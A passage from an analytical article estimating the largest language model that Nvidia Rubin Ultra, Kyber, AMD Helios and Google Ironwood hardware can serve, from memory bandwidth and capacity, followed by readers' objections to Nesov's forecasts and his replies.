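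| Rack | Memory | T | Racks in pipeline | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber as Nesov assumed | 110 TB | 12 to 13 ms | 4 | 442 |
| Kyber as announced in March 2025 | 147 TB | 32 ms | 1 | 147 |
| Rubin Ultra, 384 GB | 27.6 TB | 13.4 ms | 4 | 111 |
| Rubin Ultra, 256 GB | 18.4 TB | 8.9 ms | 7 | 129 |
| Rubin Ultra, 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 8.7 ms | 7 | 97 |
| Rubin at 13 TB/s (first announcement) | 20.7 TB | 22 ms | 2 | 41 |
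| Rubin at 19.2 TB/s (current) | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 |
| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 18.5 ms | 3 | 93 |

The announced Kyber rack had 4.6 petabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Data Center Dynamics, or 2 TB per second for each 64 GB stack. The calculation assumes 2.75 TB per second for each 24 GB stack in the reported 192 GB version, the speed Nvidia advertised for Rubin in January 2026. The 256 and 384 GB versions use HBM4E at 14 gigabits per second per wire, the bottom of TrendForce's range.

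Replacing the announced Kyber with a 72-package rack of 192 GB chips cuts memory per rack more than tenfold, but the bound falls only by a third, from 147 to 97 trillion. The reason becomes clear when the rule is written in terms of the whole rack. Since T is the rack's memory divided by its bandwidth, the bound before rounding is

largest model in trillions = 0.075 × rack bandwidth in TB/s − rack memory in TB

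Adding racks to a pipeline adds room for weights, but the racks work in sequence, so a pass can't read more weights than one rack's bandwidth allows in 37.5 ms. Memory has a minus sign in the bound because a bigger rack also has a bigger KV cache to read. The smaller rack has about a third of the announced Kyber's bandwidth, but reading its cache takes up much less of the 37.5 ms. Without rounding, the bounds would be 198 and 105 trillion, a fall of nearly half, so some of the apparent resilience comes from rounding.

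Under the formula, the 256 GB version of Rubin Ultra also has a higher bound than the 384 GB version, because both have the same bandwidth and the shorter stacks take less time to read. A forecaster who scaled model size with memory would have ranked them the other way round.

Bandwidth errors therefore matter more than capacity errors. A forecast based on Nvidia's first figures for Rubin, which had the right capacity but only 13 TB per second of bandwidth, would have put the largest model at 41 trillion parameters, half of what the current specification allows. Nvidia's cut from 22 to 19.2 TB per second, reported by TechRadar, leaves the bound at 83 trillion, but T is now exactly 15 ms, so a further cut of even 1% would reduce the pipeline to three racks and the bound to 62 trillion. Helios has 31 TB of HBM and 1.67 petabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Hardwareluxx. It has 50%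 more memory than Rubin, but its bound is only 12% higher.

The 240-trillion forecast for 2028 is more fragile than the comparison with the 2025 plan suggests. Nesov relied on a bound of 442 trillion, and the 192 GB rack allows less than a quarter of that. The rack design accounts for much of the loss. With the 256 GB package, a 144-package Kyber rack would have twice the bandwidth and memory of an Oberon rack, which would raise the bound from 129 trillion to about 258 trillion, enough for his 2028 model. A Kyber delay therefore matters about as much to this forecast as any change Nvidia makes to Rubin Ultra's memory.

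If Kyber is not ready, developers could accept slower answers or build a model with lower sparsity. On the 192 GB racks, a 240-trillion-parameter model would need a pipeline of 18 racks, and each pass would take 83 ms, which limits users to 36 tokens per second. With the same training compute and 8-fold sparsity, Nesov's method gives a model with about 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, which fits. He estimates that going from 8-fold to 30-fold sparsity is worth about twice as much compute, so the less sparse model would be lower quality despite using the same number of training operations.

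The rule is also a poor guide to cost. Seven of the small racks contain 1,008 compute dies and leave 48 TB for the KV cache, while one Kyber rack as announced has 576 dies and leaves 74 TB. Each die in the smaller racks would serve fewer than half as many conversations of a given length. A memory cut that barely changes the largest feasible model can still make that model much more expensive to run.

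### Objections and replies

Several readers found the jump from 10 to 240 trillion parameters hard to believe. Nesov replied that total parameters exaggerate the change. Training compute grows only 15-fold, and even with the gain from sparsity he put the effective increase at perhaps 20-fold, because the later model is short of data. He also argued that the cost of reading a prompt depends on active parameters, which grow sixfold, and estimated that arithmetic on Blackwell would cost 1.8 times as much as on Rubin. The later model would therefore cost about 3.3 times as much per input token, raising the price per million input tokens from $10 in 2026 to $33 in 2028.

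Another objection was that models need not grow to fill the available memory. One reader pointed out that some Chinese developers had released newer models that were smaller than their predecessors but performed similarly. Nesov answered that small models would keep improving but that this was no reason to avoid large ones. In his view, the eight-package servers of 2024 forced developers to build smaller models than their training compute justified, and larger domains would remove that constraint.

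Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the same history to serving costs instead of memory. After demand for AI products took off in 2023, developers had to spend heavily on serving, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more data. Llama 3 70B, for example, used far more training compute than Llama 2 70B but was no larger. Both explanations fit the small models of 2024, but they lead to different forecasts for 2028. If memory was the constraint, models should grow as domains do. If serving costs were the constraint, models may stay well below the bound. Nesov's reply on prices addresses the second possibility, but it depends on customers being willing to pay three times as much per token.

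Critics also disputed the assumption that each layer's experts have to stay within one domain. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has spread experts across servers joined by ordinary network links. Nesov accepted that this could work for some models but doubted that it would keep very large ones fast, because tokens would cross the slower network twice in every layer. He also thought that extra parameters add little quality once sparsity is high. If he is wrong and the approach works well for very large models, domain memory matters even less than his rule implies.

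Nesov and a reader also disagreed about how many tokens each parameter needs. The reader recommended a newer scaling law, Farseer, which implies more tokens per parameter at high compute and therefore smaller models. Nesov replied that he used measured ratios and did not depend on either law's formula. The reader answered that errors in the older Chinchilla law follow a systematic pattern, which suggests that the ratio does rise with compute. The ratio has a limited effect on Nesov's forecasts once data is scarce. Under his rule, which divides the shortfall equally, doubling the ratio reduces the final model by only 16%. Doubling the supply of unique data would reduce it by 29%, to about 170 trillion parameters in 2028. That supply is very uncertain because, as the reader noted, companies may have large stocks of images, video and code that outsiders cannot count. Nesov described the evidence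 for the equal division as vague.

### Earlier forecasts and Google's TPUs

Nesov's earlier forecasts depended more directly on Kyber. When Nvidia still called the rack NVL576, he expected that Nvidia hardware could not efficiently serve models with 30 trillion total parameters until enough Kyber racks were running, in about 2029 or perhaps late 2028. He thought Google's TPUs could do so from late 2026 or early 2027. He then speculated that a system of eight linked Oberon racks might be ready for 2027, but withdrew the idea after SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that Nvidia would build few of them. That left Kyber, with 147 TB and large-scale installation in 2028, as Nvidia's first big increase in memory per domain, so he concluded that TPUs would keep their advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until then.

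Nesov's later rule weakens that conclusion. Under it, a pipeline of four ordinary Rubin racks can serve a model with 83 trillion parameters in 2027, without Kyber and at least a year before his earlier date. The forecasts differ because the first compared the memory capacity of domains, while the second calculated how quickly they could read that memory. One reader worried that the reported Kyber delay would leave Nvidia's customers unable to compete with Google and Anthropic on large models until the generation after Rubin Ultra. Nesov's figures make this unlikely in 2027, when he expects the largest models to have about 30 trillion parameters, but it could happen in 2028.

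If one pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs forms the whole pipeline, its 49 TB holds a model of about 49 trillion parameters under the same assumptions, compared with 27 trillion for GB200 racks and 20 trillion for GB300 racks. Nesov thought that Anthropic would benefit most from this larger capacity, since it was to receive about a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026. He also warned against treating the domain as a hard limit on model size. He expected Anthropic's next large model to have around 10 trillion parameters and thought the company could serve it on its smaller Trainium2 racks, though less efficiently than on TPUs.

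The first outside measurements show Ironwood ahead on cost but don't test the advantage Nesov described. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* found that Ironwood had up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Those names usually refer to eight-package servers, which have far smaller domains than the GB200 and GB300 racks.
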